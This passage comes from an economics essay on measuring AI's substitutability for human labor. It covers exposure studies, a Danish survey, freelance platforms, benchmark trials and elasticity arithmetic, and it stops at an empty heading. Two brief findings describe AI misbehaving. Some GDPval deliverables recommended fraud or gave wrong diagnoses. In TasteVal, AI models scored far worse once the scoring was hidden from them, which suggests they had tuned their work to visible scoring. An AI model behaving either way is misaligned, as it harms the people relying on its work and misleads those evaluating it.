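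| Control | Employment growth, most exposed group relative to least exposed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Suitability for remote work | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job postings that offer remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

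Controlling for interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, changes almost nothing, because the occupations that suffer most from high rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. The control isn't perfect, because it relies on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods.

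Another possible explanation is that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. A broader version of this argument is that all exposed occupations boomed and then returned to normal. By mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed group had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple correction would have stopped in late 2022, when the gap was back at its old level. That is a good reply to the over-hiring explanation, but it doesn't rule out a longer decline that was already under way, and Frank and co-authors (2026) found that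 AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work accounts for much of the relationship between AI exposure and employment. But Brynjolfsson and co-authors followed their method as closely as they could and still found that exposure predicted less hiring of junior workers. They suspect the results differ because of the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings.

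Controlling for education cuts the estimate in half, so education is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Brynjolfsson and co-authors suggest that AI may be best at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the control removes some of AI's effect. They also suggest that something else may have hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimate is the better one. The data allow few comparisons that could settle the question, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates. But even among occupations with few graduates, young workers fared worse where exposure was high, which is evidence that schooling is not the whole explanation.

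How people use AI provides some further evidence. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the AI takes over a task or helps the user with it. In occupations where the AI took over tasks more often, by one standard deviation, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10% lower. Use that helps people had no significant effect on that age group. We wouldn't expect interest rates or remote work to produce this pattern.

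An exposure regression resembles a shift-share regression with a single national shift, the arrival of generative AI, so its validity depends on whether exposure is unrelated to other causes of change. Exposed occupations differ from the rest in pay, education and location, so this assumption is hard to accept without reservations.

In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). This matches the US pattern of fewer hires instead of lost jobs. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure, so a general hiring slump is the likelier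 cause. A researcher who looked only at exposed jobs would have attributed the whole decline to AI.

### Adopters and non-adopters in Denmark

Exposure scores do not measure whether an employer actually uses AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 Danes in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, to answer a survey about AI chatbots. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

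Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT was released. After the release, users' earnings and hours did not change relative to non-users', and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true of total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

The results for young workers bear directly on the US study. In the exposed Danish occupations, the share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points in two years, from roughly 8%. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the share fell by at most a third of a point more than at other workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encouraged them, so chatbot adoption there can explain no more than 0.14 points of the 0.6-point decline.

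These are also partial effects, but they come from a narrower comparison than the American ones. Humlum and Vestergaard compare people in the same occupation, so any effect of AI on the whole occupation cancels out, a problem they call the "missing intercept". Wages are especially uninformative here because, as with visa lotteries, employers who compete for the same workers all pay the going rate.

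Humlum and Vestergaard reply that adopters can affect other firms only by changing their own demand for labor, which would have changed the adopters' employment. This is persuasive in many cases but not all. Suppose adopters need 10% fewer hours per order and win 5% of the orders of equally large rivals. Both groups then cut staff by about 5%, and comparing them shows no effect. Firms may also stop hiring juniors because they expect to use AI later, which would reduce hiring among non-adopters as well. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this possibility. As evidence that effects on non-adopters are small, they note that 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings, and that the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark.

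A more basic limitation is that AI use did not differ much between the two groups. Where employers had taken no initiative, 41% of workers had tried chatbots at work and 7% used them every day. With encouragement, the figures were 76% and 18%. The earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saved at only 3%. Even if employers had cut every hour that chatbots saved, the gap between the two groups would probably have been smaller than the 2% that the study could detect. The Danish results are good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not replace many workers, but they are little guide to how employers would respond to much more capable AI.

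About 85% of users reported spending the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on new ones, such as checking AI output or detecting AI-written homework. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. By December 2024, this had raised the hours they worked in their newest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job, relative to non-users. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, although people who change jobs often do well for other reasons. These moves resemble the way natives are thought to shift into communication work when immigrants arrive.

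### From exposure to an elasticity

Neither kind of study yields an elasticity of substitution between AI and people. An exposure score is like a list of the skill cells immigrants are qualified to enter, without the number of immigrants who came.

A formula shows what is missing. Take an occupation whose output comes from AI and people, combined in the CES formula. If wages stay the same, a small change in the price of AI has this effect:

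% change in employment = s × (σ − ε) × % change in the price of AI

Here s is AI's share of the occupation's costs, and customers buy ε% more of the occupation's output when its price falls by 1%. As in the equipment study by Caunedo and colleagues, cheaper AI reduces employment only if σ is larger than ε.

Suppose AI becomes 10% cheaper, employment falls by 1%, and ε is 1. Then σ must be 3 if AI accounts for 5% of costs, but only 1.5 if it accounts for 20%. A researcher can't tell which value is right without knowing how much AI work is used in the occupation and at what price. Anthropic's usage data include neither, because they record only shares of conversations.

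Immigration researchers avoid this problem by checking predicted arrivals against actual arrivals, but exposure studies make only the prediction. If researchers knew how much work AI did in each occupation, they could calculate how many jobs disappear for each unit of that work, much as Borjas and Freeman did for robots. Estimating σ would also require the price of that work relative to wages.

### Freelance platforms

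Changes in demand should appear sooner on freelance platforms than in payrolls. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that an ordinary job bundles many tasks under a contract that is slow to change, whereas clients on a platform such as Upwork buy short projects one at a time. A client who can get a product description from a chatbot doesn't post the job. Since each project requires a new hire, lost jobs and fewer hires are mostly the same thing on these platforms.

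*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) compared job posts on a large platform. The data covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily automate had fallen by 21% relative to posts for jobs requiring manual skills. Posts for image-related work fell by 17% after image-generating AI arrived. Other platform studies have found similar patterns. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report declines of 20% to 50% in demand for skills such as writing and translation, and increased demand for AI-related tasks.

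The 21% is another partial effect, because anything that changed demand for all freelance work by the same percentage, such as a general fall in clients' budgets, cancels out. This comparison is cleaner than one between, say, data analysts and accountants, because few copywriters can switch to manual work and inflate the numbers in the comparison group.

Platforms also record earnings, but average pay can be misleading here too. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining job posts drew more competition among freelancers and were more complex and better paid. If clients give the easy projects to AI, average pay per project rises even though no freelancer has received a raise, and writers who relied on those projects lose income.

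The study behind the Brookings article, by Hui and co-authors, followed freelancers on Upwork. Those in more exposed occupations got about 2% fewer contracts after the new AI tools came out, and their earnings fell by about 5%, so earnings per contract fell by about 3%. Dividing the change in contracts (a quantity) by the change in earnings per contract (a price) does not necessarily give an elasticity of substitution.

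The percentage fall in freelancers' contracts divided by the percentage fall in their pay measures the elasticity of their labor supply, not the elasticity of substitution, σ. Immigration shifts the supply of labor, so the response of wages reflects employers' demand. When clients turn to AI, demand for freelancers shifts instead, and the response reflects how willing freelancers are to work for less. If contracts fall by 2% when pay falls by 3%, the elasticity of supply is about 0.7, provided the average contract involves as much work as before. To find σ, a researcher would also have to know how much AI work the clients bought and what they paid for it, which the platform doesn't record.

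AI may also change how easily freelancers can replace one another. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Siddiq and Zhang (2026) found cheaper freelancers winning 7.9% more contracts in the most exposed types of work by the end of the study period. If AI brings a beginner's work closer to an expert's, clients may care less about credentials. In the nested CES formula, AI would then raise the elasticity of substitution between skill groups, which immigration economists usually treat as constant. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the mix of projects may also have changed and that they can't fully separate the two explanations.

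### When neighboring occupations change together

How much changing occupations helps people who lose work to AI depends on which occupations they can move into. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) models workers as moving more easily between occupations that need similar skills. A data analyst can become a market researcher without much retraining, but AI can do much of that job too. Management is less exposed to AI, but its skills are less similar to an analyst's, so the move is harder.

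Fan uses O*NET data to score 306 occupations on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills. To measure exposure, Fan used ChatGPT to assess 19,200 tasks, and it rated about a third as doable by AI. These tasks are concentrated in occupations that demand cognitive skills, while tasks suited to robots and ordinary software are concentrated in manual occupations.

The key number is η, the percentage by which employment in an occupation grows when its relative wage rises by 1%. Fan estimates it from how workers responded to automation between 1980 and 2010. The estimate is 3.12 if η is assumed to be the same between all occupations. Letting η vary with skills gives 1.10 for moves between different kinds of skill, 4.8 for moves within cognitive work, 4.4 within interpersonal work and 2.1 within manual work.

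A simplified version of the model shows why this matters for pay. Suppose employers' demand for an occupation falls so much that its wage would drop by 10% if nobody left. When workers can leave for unaffected occupations, the drop shrinks to

10% × σ / (σ + η)

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between occupations in production. If σ is 1.34, the wage falls by 2.2% when workers can leave as easily as they do within cognitive work (η = 4.8). It falls by 5.5% when all similar occupations are in trouble as well and workers have to cross into a different kind of skill (η = 1.1). In the full model, between 20% and 50% of a fall in demand ends up in wages. Workers recover only about 20% of their wage losses from automation by changing occupation, compared with 30% in a standard model.

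The transition could be worse than the long-run outcome. In a scenario where AI reaches the scale of past automation by 2030, workers changing occupations at first absorb less than a third of the change in demand.

Fan assumes that machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so the model contains no estimate of how easily AI replaces labor. Fan also assumes that people who face AI are as mobile as those who faced industrial robots and older software. Everyone in the model works in some occupation, so wages adjust and there is no unemployment. The payroll data show nearly the reverse so far, with large changes in young people's employment and small changes in pay. Wages may be slow to respond, since Fan's estimates describe adjustment over decades.

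The model implies that a control group can hide AI's effect if AI affects that group too. A researcher who compared data analysts with market researchers might find no effect because AI had hurt both, just as a comparison of two cities fails when workers move between them. Comparing cognitive with manual workers avoids this error, but those groups also differ in education and many other ways.

### Shocks that could serve as AI's Mariel

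A useful supply shock would change how much AI some employers can use, for reasons unrelated to their demand for workers. It would also have to last long enough for them to change their hiring. No event so far has met all of these conditions, though several have met some.

Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block increased. In a later version of the study with more programmers, less experienced users briefly produced more during the ban. Results this unstable are a weak basis for conclusions about productivity, and the ban was too short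 and too easy to evade to affect hiring or wages.

AI service outages cut off customers' access at times that have little to do with their labor needs. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) used ChatGPT outages to study stock trading, but nobody appears to have used them to study demand for labor. A firm won't hire an employee because of a three-hour outage, but it might hire a freelancer, so a study could use hourly records from a freelance platform. It could measure only the most immediate kind of substitution.

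*Random or staggered access inside firms.* Dillon and co-authors (2025) studied a randomized offer of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. Humlum and Vestergaard, citing that study, report that take-up depended heavily on the firm and that people used Copilot mainly for tasks they could do without coordinating with colleagues. Random access is good for measuring how AI affects individual work but, like a visa lottery, it reveals little about wages.

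An experiment that randomized the *price* of AI across firms would be more useful. Suppliers could randomly assign discounts to firms for a year and record how much AI each firm bought, while payroll data would show how its staff changed. This would provide the price variation needed for the σ regression but would still miss effects on the wider labor market. No such experiment appears to have been published. Differences in employers' policies could possibly be used instead. In Denmark, firms' observable characteristics explain only 1.3% of the variation within an occupation in whether employers encourage chatbot use. These policies may still depend on things the data don't record, such as a manager's hiring plans.

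Robotaxis reach one city at a time, so researchers can compare drivers in cities that have them with drivers in cities that don't yet. The unit of work is also unusually clear, because a robotaxi trip is much the same service as a trip with a driver, and both have a price and a length. But companies choose where to launch, and they probably favor cities where demand for rides is strong or growing. That demand would hide losses among drivers, just as a boom hides the effect of immigration.

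A pause in driverless freeway rides in 2026 offers a way around this problem. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure, and the company stopped offering freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Like the end of the Bracero program, the pause removed a source of labor for reasons unrelated to drivers' pay. Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, so drivers' earnings should have risen most on trips for which the freeway is much faster, such as those to an airport. A researcher with trip records could compare earnings on these trips with earnings on short trips in the same city, before and after the pause. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

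## Testing AI and people on the same tasks

Pay and employment respond slowly to AI, and they also change for other reasons. A researcher can get a quicker answer by giving the same task to an AI system and a person, then comparing the quality, time and cost of their work. This kind of trial measures the rate at which AI can be exchanged for human labor on one task, before wages and job descriptions adjust. It doesn't need a comparison group of occupations assumed to be unaffected by AI. It can't show how many employers would switch to AI, or how wages would change if they did.

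### Blind comparisons of finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is a large trial of this kind. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, a finished product and often some reference files.

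For 220 of these tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked unlabeled deliverables by the professional and by AI models. The best of the seven models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time, so any single verdict depends a good deal on personal taste.

These scores are more than a year old, and newer models would almost certainly do better. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use and took about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. These figures compare two AI systems, and a rate of exchange also requires a person's time on the same tasks.

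GDPval has those times. The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average and GPT-5 less than five, which makes GPT-5 about 90 times faster. It was also 474 times cheaper. However, these ratios ignore bad output and the time it takes to find it. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore consider an expert who tries the model once, checks the result and does the task alone if it isn't good enough:

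average time = AI's time + checking time + (1 − w) × expert's time

Here w is the share of AI deliverables that the expert accepts. Checking takes 109 minutes, so using the model saves time only if w is above about 28%. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's in 39% of cases, and using that share as w gives 360 minutes per task. The table adds two other values of w.

| What the expert accepts | Share accepted | Minutes per task | Speed relative to an expert alone |
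|---|---|---|---|
| No AI used | | 404 | 1.0 |
| Only work better than a professional's | 39% | 360 | 1.1 |
| Any usable work | About 82% | About 185 | 2.2 |
| Everything, after checking it | 100% | 114 | 3.6 |

The 82% comes from a second round of grading, in which experts re-examined deliverables that had lost to the professional's version. They rated about 29% of these as bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest as acceptable but weaker than the professional's. So GPT-5 is either barely worth using or more than twice as fast as an expert, depending on whether equal work means better than a professional's or good enough to use.

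Even a model that never failed would be less than four times as fast, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes checking its work. A lower price for GPT-5 would save less than a dollar per task, while the check costs $86. The 109 minutes may be too high, because graders were comparing at least two deliverables. The calculation also leaves out the review that a person's work would normally get.

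The tasks are easier to hand over than most office work, because each prompt contains all the necessary context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. It had trouble working out what the task required, something employees do every day.

### Complete projects and longer tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on complete freelance projects. Freelance work suits this test because each project has a price and a client who decides whether to accept the result. Partial success counts for little, since a client who ordered an animated video can't use one that stops halfway.

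The research organization METR measures how long a task AI can handle. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks, test an AI model on the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

Converting a time horizon into a relative cost requires the price of an attempt and the time it takes to check the result. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, an attempt at an eight-hour task costs $20, and an employee who earns $50 an hour needs one hour to check it. If the employee redoes the half that fail, the average cost is $20 + $50 + 0.5 × $400, or $270, compared with $400 without AI, for a relative cost of about 0.68. Suppose the model also succeeds at a 32-hour task 10% of the time, and the attempt and the check each cost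 four times as much. The average cost is then $80 + $200 + 0.9 × $1,600, or $1,720, compared with $1,600 without AI. Employers would use AI only for the shorter task, even though it sometimes succeeds at both.

METR also uses tasks without a simple pass mark. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). One task was a constrained version of a contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible.

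### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of a researcher's job: deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. They wrote eight new AI research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

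The experts and the AI models under test described their experiments to the same AI programmer, which wrote all the code, so the results depend on their choice of experiments and not on their programming skill. The programmer ran the experiments on a single H100 chip for at most 40 hours.

In this trial, equal work means reaching the same score, and the trial measures the computing time needed to reach it. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because multipliers for individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude.

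The 2.3 is a saving in computing time, not the number of researchers whose work Opus 5.5 can do. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for the chip, the saving on a 40-hour run is worth about $57. Total cost is more relevant to substitution. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's salary of $119 an hour, for a relative cost of about 0.03. The true figure may be lower, since an employer who wanted the best of three experts' attempts would have to pay for all three.

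AI's measured rate of progress also depends heavily on what counts as equal. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing time. It has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, when measured by final score relative to the expert's. A forecast of how soon AI will replace researchers could use either number.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the work was. None of the AI models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did the experts' submissions, so this isn't evidence that the models did worse than people under the same time limit. The best experts had a clear advantage in handling chance variation. They measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

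### Work that is easy or hard to check

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to score. AI also does very well on scientific programming, where hidden tests determine the score. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the model beat expert programs on 86 of 100 tasks.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks like these and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers rejected the papers.

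*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) also points to a gap between AI and people. It showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. But these preferences are opinions, and nobody knows which proposals would have worked.

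It is less clear that the gap is growing. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of their tasks to hide from the models how the work would be scored. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both fell by more than half, so progress from one model to the next was about as fast with the scoring hidden as with it visible. Four tasks are too few to be sure, and neither drop is statistically significant. The rewritten tasks also still had well-defined problems, unlike open-ended research.

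The economic gap between the two kinds of work can widen even if AI improves equally at both, because one takes longer to check. If AI worked at GPT-5's speed and made no mistakes, but employers still checked its work, it would be about 90 times as fast as a professional on tasks checked by an automatic test, but only 3.6 times as fast on tasks where an expert has to spend 109 minutes reading the work.

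### Automating part of a task

In the GDPval calculation, the expert either accepts AI's work or starts again from scratch. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a task AI should do when a person can finish the rest. Like Lashkari and colleagues, they study computer vision tasks, such as reading X-rays or inspecting vehicles.

They treat classifying an image as a process of ruling out possibilities. Suppose a biologist has to identify an animal as one of 512 equally likely species. This takes nine yes-or-no questions, because each answer halves the number of species left. If AI narrows the list to eight, the biologist needs only three more questions, so AI has replaced two thirds of the work. The general formula is

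share of labor replaced = (U₀ − U₁) / (U₀ − U₂)

where U₀ is the uncertainty at the start, U₁ is what remains after AI's answer, and U₂ is what employers tolerate, since people also make mistakes. Li and colleagues measure uncertainty with entropy, which for equally likely options is the logarithm of their number.

To find out how accuracy depends on spending, researchers trained a vision model with 80 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of categories. They also surveyed 3,778 people about how often workers make mistakes on each task. With a small amount of training, AI replaces 80% of the labor when there are two categories and 35% when there are 500. With four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large, the figures rise to 91% and 75%.

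The last few percent are therefore expensive, and often not worth buying. In a made-up example, a firm pays $100,000 a year for the visual part of some job and can choose among three AI systems. The last column shows the total for ten such firms that share one system. (For simplicity, running the system costs nothing.)

| Share of labor replaced | Cost of the system | Total cost, one firm | Total cost, ten firms |
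|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 80% | $30,000 | $50,000 | $230,000 |
| 91% | $50,000 | $59,000 | $140,000 |
| 100% | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

A single firm does best by using the cheapest system and keeping people for a fifth of the work. Full automation would cost the firm more than using no AI, but it becomes the cheapest choice when ten firms share the cost.

The actual estimates for computer vision follow the same pattern. If every firm has to build its own system, AI is worth using for only 10.8% of pay for visual work, with 8.4% from partial automation and 2.4% from full automation. If one system for each task serves the whole economy, full automation is the cheapest option for 95.8% of that pay. Even then, computer vision replaces less than 4% of all US labor compensation.

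Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome, but their numbers support this mainly for firms that build their own systems. They treat a single system for the whole economy as an upper limit. However, suppliers already sell the same language models to firms in every industry, so a shared system may be the more realistic assumption for office work.

They also assume that AI and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but most of the pay that single firms would save still comes from tasks that AI and people share, because accuracy gets more expensive the more of it a firm buys. So the fact that AI and people work on the same task is not evidence that they are imperfect substitutes. The labor shares are also calculated, using psychological research on how long people take to choose among options. A radiologist who doesn't trust the AI's shortlist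 may look at the whole scan again, in which case AI saves much less time than the formula implies.

### Why a win rate is not an elasticity

A trial that compares AI alone with a person alone observes only the two ends of a curve. Suppose an insurer has a batch of claims that takes either 100 human hours or 100 AI hours. The table shows how many human hours the batch needs at each amount of AI, first if the two are perfect substitutes and then if their elasticity is 2. (In the second case, with equal weights, the CES formula requires the square roots of the two amounts to add up to 10.)

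| AI hours | Human hours, perfect substitutes | Human hours, elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 96 | 64 |
| 16 | 84 | 36 |
| 36 | 64 | 16 |
| 64 | 36 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows are the same in both columns, so even perfect measurements of AI alone and people alone can't show which column is right. A win rate gives even less information, because two models could both win 50% of comparisons while one costs $1 per task and the other $1,000.

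If AI can finish a task without people, the elasticity of substitution between AI and people on that task must be above one. In the CES formula, when the elasticity is one or less, nothing gets done if either input is missing. The job that contains the task may still have an elasticity of one or less.

To calculate the elasticity, a researcher needs the rate of exchange at two or more mixes:

σ = (change in the log of AI hours per human hour) / (fall in the log of the rate of exchange)

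In the last column, a small increase in AI time replaces 1.5 human hours per added AI hour at 16 AI hours and 36 human hours, but only 0.67 at 36 AI hours and 16 human hours. Between these two points, the ratio of AI to human hours rises by a factor of 5.06 and the replacement rate falls by a factor of 2.25. Dividing log 5.06 by log 2.25 gives 2, the elasticity of substitution used to generate the table. If the rate had stayed at 1.5, AI and people would be perfect substitutes.

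### A trial that varies the mix

An experiment could measure this directly:

1. Choose a task with many similar cases, such as insurance claims, and set a quality standard.
2. Randomly give each batch of cases a different AI budget, from nothing to enough for the whole batch, and draw the human workers from one pool.
3. Let people work on each batch until blind graders accept it, and record all of their time, including time spent checking and correcting AI's work.
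4. Plot human hours against AI use and calculate the rate of exchange at several points along the curve.

The trial would have to be large. If each of the two rates in the example could be wrong by 30% in either direction, the estimated elasticity could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 8.5. The result would also apply to only one task and one AI model, and researchers would have to repeat the trial when a better model came out.

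*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) comes fairly close to this design. It compares GDPval tasks done by an expert, by an expert using AI, and by AI alone. For the expert using AI, it separates time spent working from time spent waiting for the AI. On some tasks, the expert with AI took longer than the expert without it. However, these were different people, so a slow worker can make the AI look unhelpful. Each task also has only one AI-assisted version, so the comparison covers only one mix of human and AI work between all-human and all-AI.

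Some evidence suggests that the rate of exchange falls as AI does more. *Does AI speed up research?* estimates that in March 2026, AI agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's labor, but running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth. The article compares the agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the low branches. A person and the robot may each pick four apples, but once the low branches are bare, only the person can pick more. Adding robots won't replace the person if none of them can reach the high branches.

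Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of more AI thinking on the same task by making Opus 5.0 generate far more text between experiments. This raised total costs by 53% and the model's multiplier by an estimated 38%, though the confidence interval for the multiplier's gain includes zero. Because no human input changed, the result measures the returns to more AI, not the elasticity of substitution between AI and people.

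### People working with AI

How well AI replaces people in a mixed team depends on how the team divides the work. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and co-authors in which radiologists saw AI's predictions. Their diagnoses became more accurate only when they managed to combine the prediction with what they knew about the patient.

In later work, the same group compared ways of dividing classification work between AI and people. They got most of the benefit by letting AI decide the cases it was confident about and sending the rest to people. Showing people the AI's predictions added little, because people gave the predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI seemed sure.

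Suppose a clinic has 100 scans that take a radiologist ten minutes each. If the radiologist reads every scan with the AI's opinion alongside, the work still takes about 1,000 minutes, and the AI appears to replace no labor. If the clinic instead relies on the same AI alone for the 60 scans where its confidence is high, the radiologist needs only 400 minutes. Researchers who tested only the first arrangement would find a rate of exchange near zero and attribute it to the AI, when it resulted from how the clinic used the AI.

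Sorting cases by confidence also explains why the rate would fall as AI takes on more scans. The first 60 are the ones the AI handles reliably. If the clinic lowers the threshold and gives it 20 more, some of its answers will be wrong, and a radiologist will have to spend time finding and correcting them. Each of the extra scans will therefore save less time than each of the first 60.

### Equal output without equal acceptance

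An employer who uses an AI's work bears the risk of its mistakes, while a grader in a blind trial does not. In the second round of GDPval grading, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables, or a little under 2% of all its deliverables, as catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. An employer who used everything unchecked would save about $360 per task. If each catastrophic mistake cost $20,000, the expected loss would also be about $360 per task, which would cancel the saving. A loss of that size is unlikely for a marketing brochure, but a mistake in a medical report could cost far more, and the hospital would probably be liable.

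Results from a trial may also fail to carry over to the workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) discusses a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well when its developer validated it but failed in hospitals.

Licensing can prevent substitution no matter how good the work is. Suppose the law requires a licensed engineer to spend an hour on every building plan. Cheaper AI can't remove that hour, so once AI has taken over everything else, the elasticity of substitution is effectively zero. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI legal advice, and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, a foreign-trained doctor without a local license may end up in a job below their qualifications, which is one form of downgrading. Licensing rules can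 change much faster than skills, so an elasticity estimated while a ban is in force may be useless after the ban is repealed.

Some customers prefer a person even when the work is the same. Blind grading hides this preference by design, though not completely, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name in GDPval. Researchers could measure the preference by showing customers identical work with a randomly chosen label, "made by a person" or "made by AI", and asking what they would pay. If people would pay $100 for a eulogy by a human writer and $60 for the same text by an AI, the AI version would have to be at least $40 cheaper before they switched, even though blind graders would rate the two equally.

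## Tracking substitutability task by task

A trial shows how much human work one AI model can replace on one task at one time. To find out whether substitution is getting easier, researchers have to repeat the measurement and combine it with records of what buyers ordered and paid. A working procedure has five steps:

1. Choose tasks narrow enough to have a price.
2. Group them by who competes for the work.
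3. Record the quantity, price and quality of human and AI work in each group.
4. Estimate the rate of exchange, the elasticity of substitution and the relative cost separately.
5. Repeat all of this on a fixed schedule, with the same rules each time.

No organization appears to do all five for any task. Translation is a good task to start with because it has a clear unit of work, published prices and more than a decade of competition from machines.

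### Choosing and grouping tasks

A task is narrow enough to track when buyers pay for it separately and one unit of it is much like the next. "Translator" is too broad because the job covers several such tasks. The Translation Centre for the Bodies of the European Union charges €91.50 for a page of an ordinary document, about €41 for a page of trade mark text and €43 for a minute of subtitles, according to its *Budget 2026* (2025). AI may do one of these tasks well and another badly. Some work, such as the research a lawyer does before drafting a contract, never gets its own price. A tracker can include such work only through a trial that records how long people take and what they earn.

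The groups should contain people and AI systems that compete for the same orders. Credentials and benchmark scores are poor guides to this because AI systems, like immigrants, may do work below their apparent qualifications. A better guide is who did the work before a buyer moved it to AI, and whom else the buyer asked for a quote.

Translation also shows why one occupation may need several groups. When Google introduced a much better translation system based on neural networks, the number of translation jobs on a large freelance platform fell considerably for the languages it covered. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)* reports that the decline was larger for standardized jobs than for creative ones. User manuals and advertising slogans therefore belong in separate groups, even if the same person translates both.

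Researchers should fix the groups before they see any results. In the dispute over immigrants and natives, counting high school students as dropouts was enough to change the estimate. Dustmann and Schönberg warn that studies often set up their regressions too differently for their results to be compared. A tracker that changed its setup every year would have the same problem comparing its own results over time.

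### What to record

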